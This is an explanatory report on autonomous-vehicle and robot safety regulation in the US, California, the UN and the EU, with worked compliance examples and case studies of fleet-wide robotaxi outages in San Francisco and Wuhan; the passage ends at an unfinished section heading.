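- The SELF DRIVE Act would set safety standards, override state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel approved it by 12 votes to 11 in February, but Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted against it, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports.
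- In May the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a broader car-safety bill by 48 to 1, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). That bill had no major provisions on automated vehicles. Bob Latta, a Republican, withdrew an amendment that would have added a framework for them after committee leaders promised to advance one in the summer, according to Legis1.
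- The BUILD America 250 Act, a highway funding bill, would require makers of driverless trucks to submit a "safety case", a documented argument that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. It covers commercial vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds and leaves out most robotaxis, according to the law firm Sidley in *The BUILD America 250 Act*. A House committee approved it by 62 to 2 in May.

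Marquette (2026) reports in *Highway bill offers big boost to autonomous trucking* that an advocate for small trucking companies worried the highway bill would let manufacturers certify themselves. Requiring a safety case would still be more than current federal law requires, but much would depend on whether officials had to approve it before a truck went on the road.

The bill never reached a vote of the full House. Current highway funding runs out on 11 December, and Congress will probably extend it into 2027, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026). A new Congress convenes on 3 January, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse. The vehicle bill closest to a vote would instead ban connected vehicles and parts from foreign adversaries. The House is due to consider it next week, according to Land Line's *Cybersecurity concerns fuel OOIDA’s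 support for Connected Vehicle bill* (2026).

### California

California requires permission before an automated vehicle uses its roads, even though federal law does not. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the vehicle to the public. To get a deployment permit, a manufacturer must:

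- state the roads, weather and speeds the vehicle can handle, and certify that it can't drive itself outside them;
- certify that the vehicle meets the federal standards or has an exemption;
- fit a recorder that stores at least 30 seconds of data before a collision;
- declare, on the basis of its own tests, that the vehicle is safe for the public.

The permit is a licence, but most of the evidence behind it comes from the manufacturer. The DMV checks the application and can refuse it, but it doesn't run its own driving test as it does for human drivers.

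The 2018 rules excluded heavy trucks by limiting permits to vehicles under 10,001 pounds. The DMV published a revision in April 2025 and amended it that December. The revised text opens all three permits to heavy vehicles, with exceptions such as those carrying hazardous materials in bulk. It also requires a safety case and at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, area or speeds, where before it could only suspend the permit or do nothing.

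The law also left police with no driver to cite when they stopped an empty car. Under a 2024 state law that took effect on 1 July 2026, an officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The same law requires companies to keep their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official request. A bill by Kevin Mullin, a California congressman, would require a similar two-minute response nationwide.

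Companies that charge for rides also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services. The commission requires a passenger safety plan and regular trip data. In August 2023 it allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, over the objections of the city's fire department. Eleven weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Unlike a federal recall, which requires a company to fix its cars, the DMV's suspension could take them off the road the same day.

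### UN and EU rules

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, writes rules that more than 50 countries can adopt. Under its 1958 Agreement, a country that applies a UN Regulation accepts approvals granted under that regulation by other countries that apply it.

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways. It took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, and an amendment in force since 2023 raised this to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The system must normally give at least ten seconds' warning before the driver has to take over, and must bring the car to a safe stop if the driver does not respond.

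Unlike most laws on AI, Regulation 157 has a numerical test for a specific decision. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles, in metres per second. The formula assumes braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and a car pulls in front of it at about 17 km/h, so that v is 12 m/s. The limit is 12/12 + 0.35 = 1.35 seconds, or a gap of about 16 metres. If the gap is larger and the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must not hit it. The test applies in the same way to a hand-written program and a neural network.

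Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity and Regulation 156 covers software updates. Under both, an authority first audits the manufacturer's processes and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years, then approves individual vehicle types. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to look for ways an attacker could interfere with the vehicle, protect against them and report on its monitoring at least once a year. Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to record every software version and check, before each update, whether the update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. An update that fails partway through must leave the car with a working older version or in a safe state.

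The World Forum has also written a regulation covering all kinds of automated driving systems, which it planned to adopt in June 2026. It has two versions: a UN Regulation for countries that use type approval, and a global technical regulation for countries that don't, such as the United States. Governments have six months to object to a new UN Regulation, so one adopted in June 2026 could not take effect before about January 2027. US officials helped to shape the global technical regulation, but it binds US manufacturers only if NHTSA turns it into a federal rule.

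The regulation combines several kinds of evidence because no single test could cover every situation a car might face. The manufacturer writes a safety case to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Assessors audit the safety case and the company's safety management, and test the vehicle on tracks and public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in use and report serious events and general performance to the authority.

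The EU already had a similar scheme. **Regulation 2022/1426** allows type approval of fully automated vehicles, including driverless shuttles in a defined area and cars that park themselves. It requires a safety case, an audit and physical tests. Manufacturers can use simulation if they show that the simulator is credible. They must report urgent safety problems within a month and send a general report every year. As adopted, the regulation was subject to the EU's small-production limit of 1,500 cars of one type a year, which is less than Zoox's US allowance. The AI Act mostly leaves cars to EU vehicle law.

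### One software release under each regime

Suppose a robotaxi company runs Level 4 services in San Francisco and Hamburg. Its driving policy is a single network. The company retrains this network on three months of new recordings, mostly to improve its behaviour around roadworks. The cars, sensors and streets stay the same.

| Regime | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | No approval or notice, as long as the car still meets the safety standards or the terms of an exemption | Crash reports within five days or monthly; a defect report within five working days of finding a defect |
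| California | No new permit if the roads, speeds and conditions are unchanged | Collision reports to the DMV; notices of noncompliance; trip data for the utilities commission |
| EU and UN | A recorded assessment of what the update changes; if it affects the approved driving system, an updated safety case and an extension of the approval | Monitoring, reports of urgent problems within a month and a yearly report |

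In the United States, the same release of a driving model can be an ordinary update or a recall. If the company retrained the model because its cars were hitting traffic cones, the release remedies a defect and the company has to report it. The company does not have to report a release that only makes the driving less clumsy. Whether a release is a recall therefore depends largely on the company's own judgment of its software, though NHTSA can investigate and reach a different conclusion.

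If the release also let the cars use motorways or drive in fog, the company would have to apply to California to amend its permit. Retraining on new data could change how the whole car behaves without triggering this requirement.

In Hamburg, the company would struggle to argue that a retrained policy doesn't affect the approved system, since the policy is most of that system. It would have to show the authority that the new version is still safe, and the technical service might repeat some of the tests. Companies that release software every few weeks will probably try to agree with the authority in advance on which changes need a full review. Without such an agreement, each improvement and safety fix has to wait for review.

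### What regulators learn about the model

None of these regimes sets a threshold for training compute or requires manufacturers to report it. Nor do they require the public summary of training data that providers of general-purpose models must publish under the AI Act. NHTSA can request almost any information in a defect investigation, including records of how a company trained its model, but only after it has found a reason to investigate. California's permit application covers the manufacturer's test results and where and how the vehicle drives.

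Type approval goes further, since Regulation 157 requires the manufacturer to outline its software, identify its design methods and tools, and keep more detailed material ready for inspection. An assessor who reads the safety case can ask how the company chose its training data, whether it kept test recordings separate, and how it decided that the data covered enough snow or night driving. But how closely the assessor examines these choices depends on their skill and curiosity. The documentation rules were written when engineers could point to the part of the software that detects a pedestrian, and a single learned network may have no such part.

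### Are outcomes enough?

Supporters of outcome-based rules can point out that harm from cars can be seen and counted. Human crash rates provide a benchmark for automated driving, whereas there is no good baseline for judging how often a chatbot helps someone make a weapon. NHTSA identified the problem at emergency scenes from how cars behaved on the road. Inspecting the models' weights would have been much less useful, since engineers can't reliably predict a car's behaviour from them. Measuring compute would not have helped either, because a bigger model might handle flares better or worse. Outcome rules also let companies change their methods, and a test of how a car responds when another vehicle cuts in still applies when the industry moves from separate programs to a single network.

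The difficulty is that serious outcomes are rare and models change often. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet has a lower death rate than this, it would have to drive about 250 million miles without a single death:

3.0 ÷ (1.2 × 10^-8 deaths per mile) = 2.5 × 10^8 miles

The 3.0 is used because the chance of seeing no deaths when three are expected is about 5 per cent. If 2,500 robotaxis, the number Zoox may deploy in a year, each drove 60,000 miles a year, they would take 20 months to drive the required 250 million miles. If the company released a new model every month, each version would drive 12.5 million miles. Human drivers would kill an average of 0.15 people over that distance, so deaths can't show whether any one release is safe.

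A regulator could detect changes in safety sooner by counting injuries. Human drivers injure roughly 75 people per 100 million miles, or about nine in 12.5 million, so a large change between versions could show up within a month or two. The regulator would need the miles driven and the version involved in every crash, and the federal order doesn't make both public. It could also miss a release that was better on average but much worse in one rare situation, such as a collapsed bridge.

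A learned policy also makes it harder to prove that a fix worked. In a conventional program, engineers can usually trace what else a one-line correction affects. But retraining a single network on thousands of roadworks may also slightly change its behaviour at pedestrian crossings, and the only way to find out is to test everything again. NHTSA's plan for repeatable tests has a related problem, because a company that knows the tests can train its policy on them. The tests would then measure how well the policy had learned them rather than how well it drives. Randomly varying the tests would help, but it would make it harder for two laboratories to get identical results, as the federal standards require.

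Those difficulties are a stronger argument for better evidence about driving than for regulating compute. If every crash report included mileage and the software version, regulators could compare releases. Assessors could also ask for a short account of what the training data covers, which would take the company little effort because it already has the recordings. If that account had shown hardly any emergency scenes, assessors would have had a useful warning before cars started blocking ambulances. However, a company can have thousands of such recordings and still train a model that ignores flares.

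## EU product-safety law for vehicles, machinery and robots

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" AI systems. An AI system inside a lift, a medical device or a robot can be high-risk regardless of how much compute its developer used. The driving model of a driverless car is also high-risk, but the Act leaves it to vehicle law. Since July 2026 the Act has treated machinery, which includes most robots, in the same way.

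### When AI in a product is high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces the rule. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it meets both of these conditions:

- It is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or it is itself such a product.
- The product has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before sale.

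A learned system that stops lift doors closing on people, for example, is high-risk because new lifts need an outside check. A recommender doesn't meet this test for high-risk systems because it isn't part of any listed product. Robots usually don't meet it either, because EU law lets manufacturers assess most machines themselves.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that only provides convenience, automation or better performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

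A VLA that controls a box-packing robot has no protective purpose, so its classification depends on whether its failure would endanger anyone. A heavy arm that moves wrongly could hurt someone, but if a separate system stops the arm whenever a person comes close, the manufacturer can argue that the VLA's failure alone endangers nobody. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) include about five pages on safety components, but they date from May, before the new definition became law.

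### The two lists in Annex I

Section A of Annex I to the AI Act lists laws on products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to these products. The manufacturer needs a risk-management system, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. Whoever assesses the product under its own law also checks these requirements. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a Section A law already protects people equally well, so that manufacturers can skip the matching parts of the AI Act.

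Section B lists laws on road vehicles, tractors, trains, ships' equipment, aircraft and, since July, machinery. Under Article 2(2), only a few parts of the Act apply to high-risk AI in these products: the classification rule, an article on real-world testing, and a group of closing articles that mostly amend other laws.

A driverless car's driving policy is high-risk because it is a safety component of a vehicle that an authority must approve. Oddly, the same fact exempts it from the high-risk requirements. The car's voice assistant isn't high-risk, so the Act's ordinary transparency rules still apply, and the company must make sure drivers know they are talking to an AI.

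The AI Act regulates driving policies only indirectly, by telling the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. This instruction has applied since 27 July 2026, but no vehicle rule based on it appears to exist yet. The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles dates from 2022, two years before the Act, and a recital of the Omnibus still says that the Section B laws will take up the requirements "in due course". There is no deadline for vehicles. The Commission could also consider a requirement, such as the one on training data, and decide that vehicle law doesn't need it.

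The article on testing lets each member state allow companies to test high-risk AI in Section B products under real conditions, outside the usual test schemes. A state that does so must adopt a framework, notify the Commission and agree a testing plan with each company. A carmaker may therefore be able to test this way in one country but not in another.

### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its main changes for products are these:

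| Subject | Original AI Act | Since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties for AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Start of high-risk duties in listed fields such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Machinery | Section A: the Act's requirements apply directly | Section B: the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
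| Safety component | "Safety function" undefined | Defined by its purpose; mere convenience excluded unless failure endangers health and safety |
| Outside checks required only for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference | Could make the AI high-risk | No longer count |

The delays don't depend on whether technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't expect further extensions, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Manufacturers can also keep selling existing designs without meeting the new duties until they change the design significantly. For a surgical robot, selling one unit before August 2028 is enough to qualify. Replacing the robot's AI model with a much more capable one would probably count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether a long series of small updates would.

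For machinery, the Commission must use delegated acts. It writes these detailed rules itself, and Parliament or the governments can block but not amend them. The acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

Trade unionists from the European Trade Union Confederation criticise the move in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake when someone steps in front of it but fails to recognise a colleague, so the driver has to brake by hand. Nobody can work out afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that workers now face uncertainty until 2028 and may end up with weaker rules than the AI Act's.

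The limbo is partly due to the new dates. High-risk duties for AI in products would have started in August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A, so the move itself causes no delay if the Commission finishes on time. But the unions are right that the new arrangement is riskier. If the Commission is late, the AI Act's own requirements won't apply to machinery in the meantime, because Article 2(2) excludes it from them. Until specific machinery standards exist, manufacturers can follow the standards written for the AI Act, but these can only help them meet legal requirements that already exist.

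### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It defines machinery as parts linked "for a specific application", at least one of which moves under power. It excludes cars and other vehicles that need type approval. A pavement delivery robot normally counts as machinery, but the regulation doesn't cover the risks it creates by moving on public roads, which fall under national traffic law.

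According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, manufacturers must assess the machine's risks, meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the regulation, write technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment. They then attach the CE mark to declare that the machine complies. For most machines, the manufacturer does all of this itself, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

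Six categories need assessment by a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a national government has approved. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two concern systems that perform safety functions and have, in the European Parliament's summary, "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". One covers such systems sold separately as safety components, and the other covers machines with such a system built in. For these machines, the notified body assesses only the built-in system.

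The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could mean a system that keeps learning after sale, or any system whose behaviour came from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. The recitals support the narrower meaning, since they mention machinery that "can learn to perform new actions" and an intended evolution of behaviour during the product's life. But one of the regulation's criteria for requiring outside assessment is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. This supports the broader meaning, because a neural network is hard to assess even if its weights never change.

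The braking system on the unions' forklift is clearly a safety component, since its purpose is to prevent collisions. But if "self-evolving" means that a system keeps learning after it leaves the factory, and the forklift's network stays fixed, the braking system doesn't trigger an outside check. The AI then isn't high-risk, so the Commission's future machinery rules, which cover only high-risk AI, wouldn't apply to it. That seems a bigger gap than the two-year wait.

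Annex III adds several requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy:

- The risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves as intended, and must address software updates that the manufacturer already foresees.
- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must record data on the safety-related decisions its software makes, and the records must last for a year.
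- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.
- Where relevant, the machine must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why.

If sensor data controls a safety-related operation, the Machinery Regulation also requires the technical documentation to describe the system's limits and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated it. This requirement is closer to the AI Act than the unions suggest when they write that the regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. However, the regulation has no detailed rules on training data quality.

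### A warehouse robot arm

Suppose a robotics company buys an arm from one supplier and a VLA from another. It adds a gripper and sells the finished robot under its own name to a warehouse, where the robot packs boxes beside workers.

The bare arm is probably "partly completed machinery", because it can't perform a specific application by itself. The robotics company completes and sells it, so the company is the manufacturer of the finished robot. If the warehouse assembled the same parts for its own use, the warehouse would be the manufacturer.

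The company's simplest option is to keep the VLA out of the safety system. It can install laser scanners that cut in when a person enters a zone around the arm. ISO 13855, the international standard for positioning such sensors, assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If the arm takes half a second to stop and the company allows 1.2 metres for a person's reach, the zone must extend:

1.6 m/s × 0.5 s + 1.2 m = 2.0 m

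This calculation does not depend on the VLA. Even if the model misread an instruction or tried to pick up a worker's hand, the arm would still stop before the worker reached it. The company would need other measures for hazards that cross the two-metre line, such as a heavy box thrown by the arm, so it would probably limit the arm's speed and the weight it lifts. An ordinary controller that overrides the model could enforce those limits.

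In this design the company has to:

1. define the task, for example "packing items under 2 kg from this belt", and the space in which the arm may move;
2. assess the risks, including those from VLA updates it already expects;
3. test the scanners, limits and emergency stop, and document the results;
4. write instructions, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

It doesn't need a notified body, and the vision-language-action model (VLA) isn't high-risk under the AI Act. The AI-specific machinery rules due in 2028 wouldn't cover it either.

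If the company replaces the scanners with a camera system that learns to recognise people and keeps learning in the warehouse, the arm can work closer to people. But a learned, self-evolving system now performs the safety function, so the company needs a notified body to assess it, and the system becomes high-risk. If another firm sells the camera system separately as a safety component, that firm is its manufacturer and has to get the assessment. The same would be true of a VLA supplier that sold its model as a way to keep people safe.

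The warehouse might later fine-tune the VLA on its own recordings. If this only teaches the arm to handle a new shape of box, the warehouse remains a user. Teaching the arm to open parcels with a blade, which the manufacturer never planned, is a "substantial modification" if the new hazard requires a guard that changes the existing safety control system. The warehouse must then carry out a new conformity assessment, as the manufacturer would. The test depends on the hazard and the protection it needs, not on how much compute the training used, so it avoids the main oddity of the Commission's one-third rule for general-purpose models.

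If a warehouse also used the robot's cameras to rate its workers' performance, that system would probably be high-risk under the AI Act's rules on workforce management, and the Act's requirements would apply directly from December 2027.

### A household humanoid

Suppose a company sells a 60 kg humanoid robot for the home. It connects to Wi-Fi and runs a VLA from another firm. The owner can ask it to load the washing machine or tidy a child's bedroom.

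The company first has to find out which law applies. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU laws on electrical or radio equipment. Its recitals give the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi, which counts as radio equipment. A company could argue that a robot that does the laundry is also a household appliance. The counter-argument is that a humanoid with arms and legs, unlike a washing machine that does one job in one place, has the hazards that machinery law exists to control.

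**If the robot is a household appliance,** the law on radio equipment governs its physical safety, which the manufacturer can assess itself. Radio equipment is in Section A, so the AI Act could in principle apply directly. But any outside checks the robot might need would only cover matters such as radio spectrum, and these no longer make the AI high-risk. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation would still apply to risks that the more specific laws miss. It requires companies to consider a product's learning functions, but it doesn't require an outside assessment.

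**If the robot is machinery,** it falls under the same rules as the warehouse arm, but they are much harder to satisfy. The company can't keep people two metres away from a robot that has to hand them a cup, so it must rely on sensing and force limits, some of which may be learned. Whether the robot needs assessment by a notified body could again depend on the meaning of "self-evolving".

An emergency stop is also less useful on a two-legged robot, which falls over when it loses power, whereas a warehouse arm's brakes hold it still. A 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.7 metres releases about 410 joules, roughly as much as a 10 kg weight falling four metres. Cutting the power can therefore injure the person it was meant to protect. The company would have to show that the robot can sit or lie down safely, or that it can detect a child beside it.

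Another problem is that the Machinery Regulation defines a specific application as well-defined operations for which the manufacturer designed the product, which doesn't cover whatever the owner asks for. A careful company would publish a list of tasks and make the robot refuse everything else, but that would remove much of what makes a VLA useful. The company would also have to assume that owners know far less about robots than warehouse staff do.

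The result could change if the company marketed the same humanoid for helping disabled people get out of bed, because the robot might then count as a medical device. If the device's risk class required an outside check, the VLA could become high-risk under Section A, and the AI Act's requirements would apply directly from August 2028.

### Where the model supplier's duties end

The AI Act covers product manufacturers that sell an AI system with a product under their own name, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Machinery Regulation makes the manufacturer solely responsible for the conformity assessment. A robot company therefore can't avoid these duties on the ground that it didn't train the model.

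The company may have trouble getting the information it needs, though. For high-risk systems in Section A, the Omnibus requires the company and its model supplier to sign an agreement on information, technical access and other assistance. Free, open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models aren't, even if open-source. Suppliers that break the rule risk a fine. If a robot company turns a general AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also help, for example by disclosing known failure modes, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may use its system that way, which it can do with one line in its terms.

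Article 2(2) exempts machinery from all of this, including the rule on supplier agreements, which isn't among the requirements that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. So a robot company can be fully legally responsible for a learned safety system while its supplier has no duty under the high-risk rules to explain how that system fails. Larger robot companies can insist on this information in their contracts, but a start-up that buys from Google may not have the leverage.

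If the VLA counts as a general-purpose model, which is uncertain for some VLAs, its supplier has separate duties under the AI Act. It must provide documentation of the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, unless the model is open-source and doesn't carry systemic risk as the Act defines it. Article 2(2) doesn't remove this duty, because it covers AI systems in products, not the models those systems use.

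| Robot | Outside assessment? | VLA or safety AI high-risk? | Must a supplier help under the high-risk rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with laser scanners | No | No | No |
| Arm with a people detector that keeps learning | Yes, for the detector | Yes, under future machinery rules | No |
| Humanoid as a household appliance | Not for physical safety | No | No |
| Humanoid as machinery, with learned but fixed safety functions | Depends on "self-evolving" | Depends on "self-evolving" | No |
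| Humanoid as a medical device | Depends on its risk class | Yes, if it needs an outside assessment | Yes, from August 2028 |

One company may also answer to two sets of regulators. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but not over those in Annex I products. If Google sold a robot that ran Gemini Robotics, the AI Office would supervise the model and national authorities would supervise the robot.

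Suppliers still have a reason to care about safety because they may have to pay compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the robot.

### US agencies and standards for humanoids

In the United States, the same VLA falls under different agencies depending on where the robot works. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers the warehouse arm. It has no robot-specific standard and relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance, and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. These duties fall on the warehouse as employer, not on the robot's manufacturer. Federal law requires no conformity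 assessment before the arm is sold, so buyers often write industry standards into their contracts.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission covers household humanoids. It doesn't approve products before sale and has no mandatory standard for humanoids. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it within 24 hours, and the agency can seek a recall. Much like the federal approach to cars, this system depends on someone noticing a defect after the robots are in use.

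Technical standards could fill some of these gaps in both places, but they are more developed for robot arms than for humanoids. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was updated in 2025 and has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, but it dates from 2014, before robots could follow open-ended instructions.

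In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively to stay upright. It concerns industrial robots, so it wouldn't settle the requirements for humanoids in homes. That year an IEEE study group called for standards on how to classify humanoids, measure their stability and manage their contact with people. In the EU, following a standard creates a legal presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. Without such a standard, a humanoid manufacturer has to justify its own tests for each requirement, and two manufacturers could reasonably choose very different tests.

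## Fleet-wide failure and remote compromise

Product-safety and vehicle authorities examine one machine or design at a time. But a robotaxi company's thousands of cars share software, a mobile network and a team of remote helpers, so a single fault can stop many of them at once. This is a correlated failure, in which many units fail together because they share software, a network or a supplier.

### The same average with a much worst day

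Suppose a company runs 3,800 robotaxis around the clock, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour of stopping in its lane. The expected number of stops is:

3,800 × 1/100,000 = 0.038 per hour

That is one every 26 hours, or about 333 a year. The average is the same whether each car stops for a separate reason or one shared cause stops them all, but with a shared cause the stops happen together.

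| | Independent causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average stops per year | 333 | 333 |
| At least 2 cars stop in the same hour | About every two months | About every 11 years |
| At least 3 cars | About every 13 years | About every 11 years |
| At least 100 cars | Practically never (less than 1 chance in 10^300 in any hour) | About every 11 years |
| All 3,800 cars | Practically never | About every 11 years |

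A city can easily deal with one stalled car a day. Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous vehicles at George Mason University, says each Waymo hold-up takes about 20 minutes on average to resolve, according to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo's summary of a Fast Company investigation. At that rate, clearing 100 stalled cars would take 33 hours of work, and clearing 3,800 would take about 1,270 hours, or more than a day for 50 crews.

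Real fleets fall somewhere between the two columns. If a tenth of each car's risk came from a shared cause, the whole fleet would stop about once in 114 years, and the other stops would be scattered. Adding cars would make the shared failure larger but not more frequent. The number of stops per mile is the same in both columns, so it wouldn't reveal the shared risk.

### The San Francisco power cut

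On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many asked at once that the workers fell behind, and the cars waited where they were.

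A queue like this can form suddenly. Suppose 70 remote workers each handle one request a minute. Together they can handle 60 requests a minute with little delay, but at 80 the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits more than four minutes. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area on the day of the blackout, so each assistant would have had more than 11 cars even if all 70 had worked only on San Francisco.

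Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that each lasted at least two minutes. Many cars stopped more than once, so fewer than 1,593 cars were involved, though some accounts give that figure as the number of cars. Waymo had refused to disclose the figure at a hearing in January, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company.

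At least three of the stalled cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and held up firefighters on their way to two fires, including one at the substation. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. City staff called the company's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The city's emergency director complained that her staff were becoming Waymo's "default roadside assistance". In its filing to the state utilities regulator, Waymo said it knew of only two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves.

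Waymo suspended the service that evening and later updated the whole fleet so that the cars could recognise a regional power cut and cross dark junctions with less help. California's response took longer:

- New rules from the state's DMV require companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, Digital Policy Alert reports.
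- Companies must also give emergency workers access to a manual override, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.
- On 14 August the state's utilities commission approved Waymo's revised procedures for rider safety during disruptions (CPUC (2026) published the decision).

A company could answer every emergency call within 30 seconds and still have too few remote workers for its cars. Cummings wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophe, according to the Reuters analysis in NDTV's *Are Driverless Taxis Really The Future?* (2025). Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants companies to prove they could cope with an earthquake. Both think operators should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to a passage of the same analysis quoted by the blog funkyweird (2025).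 A size threshold would be sensible here because more cars can stall together in a larger fleet.

### Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began to receive calls about robotaxis stopped in the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. At least 100 had stopped, a traffic officer said in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The fault probably didn't stop every Apollo Go car in the city, since the service had more than 1,000 there as of late 2024, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

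Some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but people on elevated roads did not want to step out into traffic. One passenger said the emergency button kept cutting him off and he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to the Chinese portal ifeng. Police reported no injuries. Videos showed other drivers rear-ending stationary cars.

Police blamed a "system failure" in their preliminary statement, and no official explanation has gone much further. There are three clues to the cause:

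- About half an hour after one car stopped, an automated message told its passenger that there was a "network issue", as Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports.
- Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops were more likely to come from a broken link between the cars and Baidu's servers than from the driving software.
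- In July an article on ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), stated as fact that the cars had lost contact with the cloud and stopped as a precaution, but it gave no source.

A Wuhan transport official promised on 2 April that the findings would be made public. Five months later Baidu still hadn't disclosed the cause or what it had fixed, according to FintecDaily (2026). The network explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

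In response to the Wuhan incident, three Chinese agencies, including the industry ministry, ordered cities with robotaxis to carry out a full safety review, according to EFE's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026). In April the authorities stopped issuing permits, so no company could add driverless cars to its fleet, begin new trials or enter another city. The review ended in late June and the authorities gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By early August people could hail Apollo Go cars again in three districts of Wuhan.

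The freeze penalized Baidu's rivals for Baidu's outage. This is defensible if regulators suspected that other fleets depended on their networks in the same way, because the review gave them a chance to find out. But the authorities have published neither the cause of the outage nor the results of the review, so companies elsewhere can't check whether their own cars have the same weakness.

### Waymo's recalls

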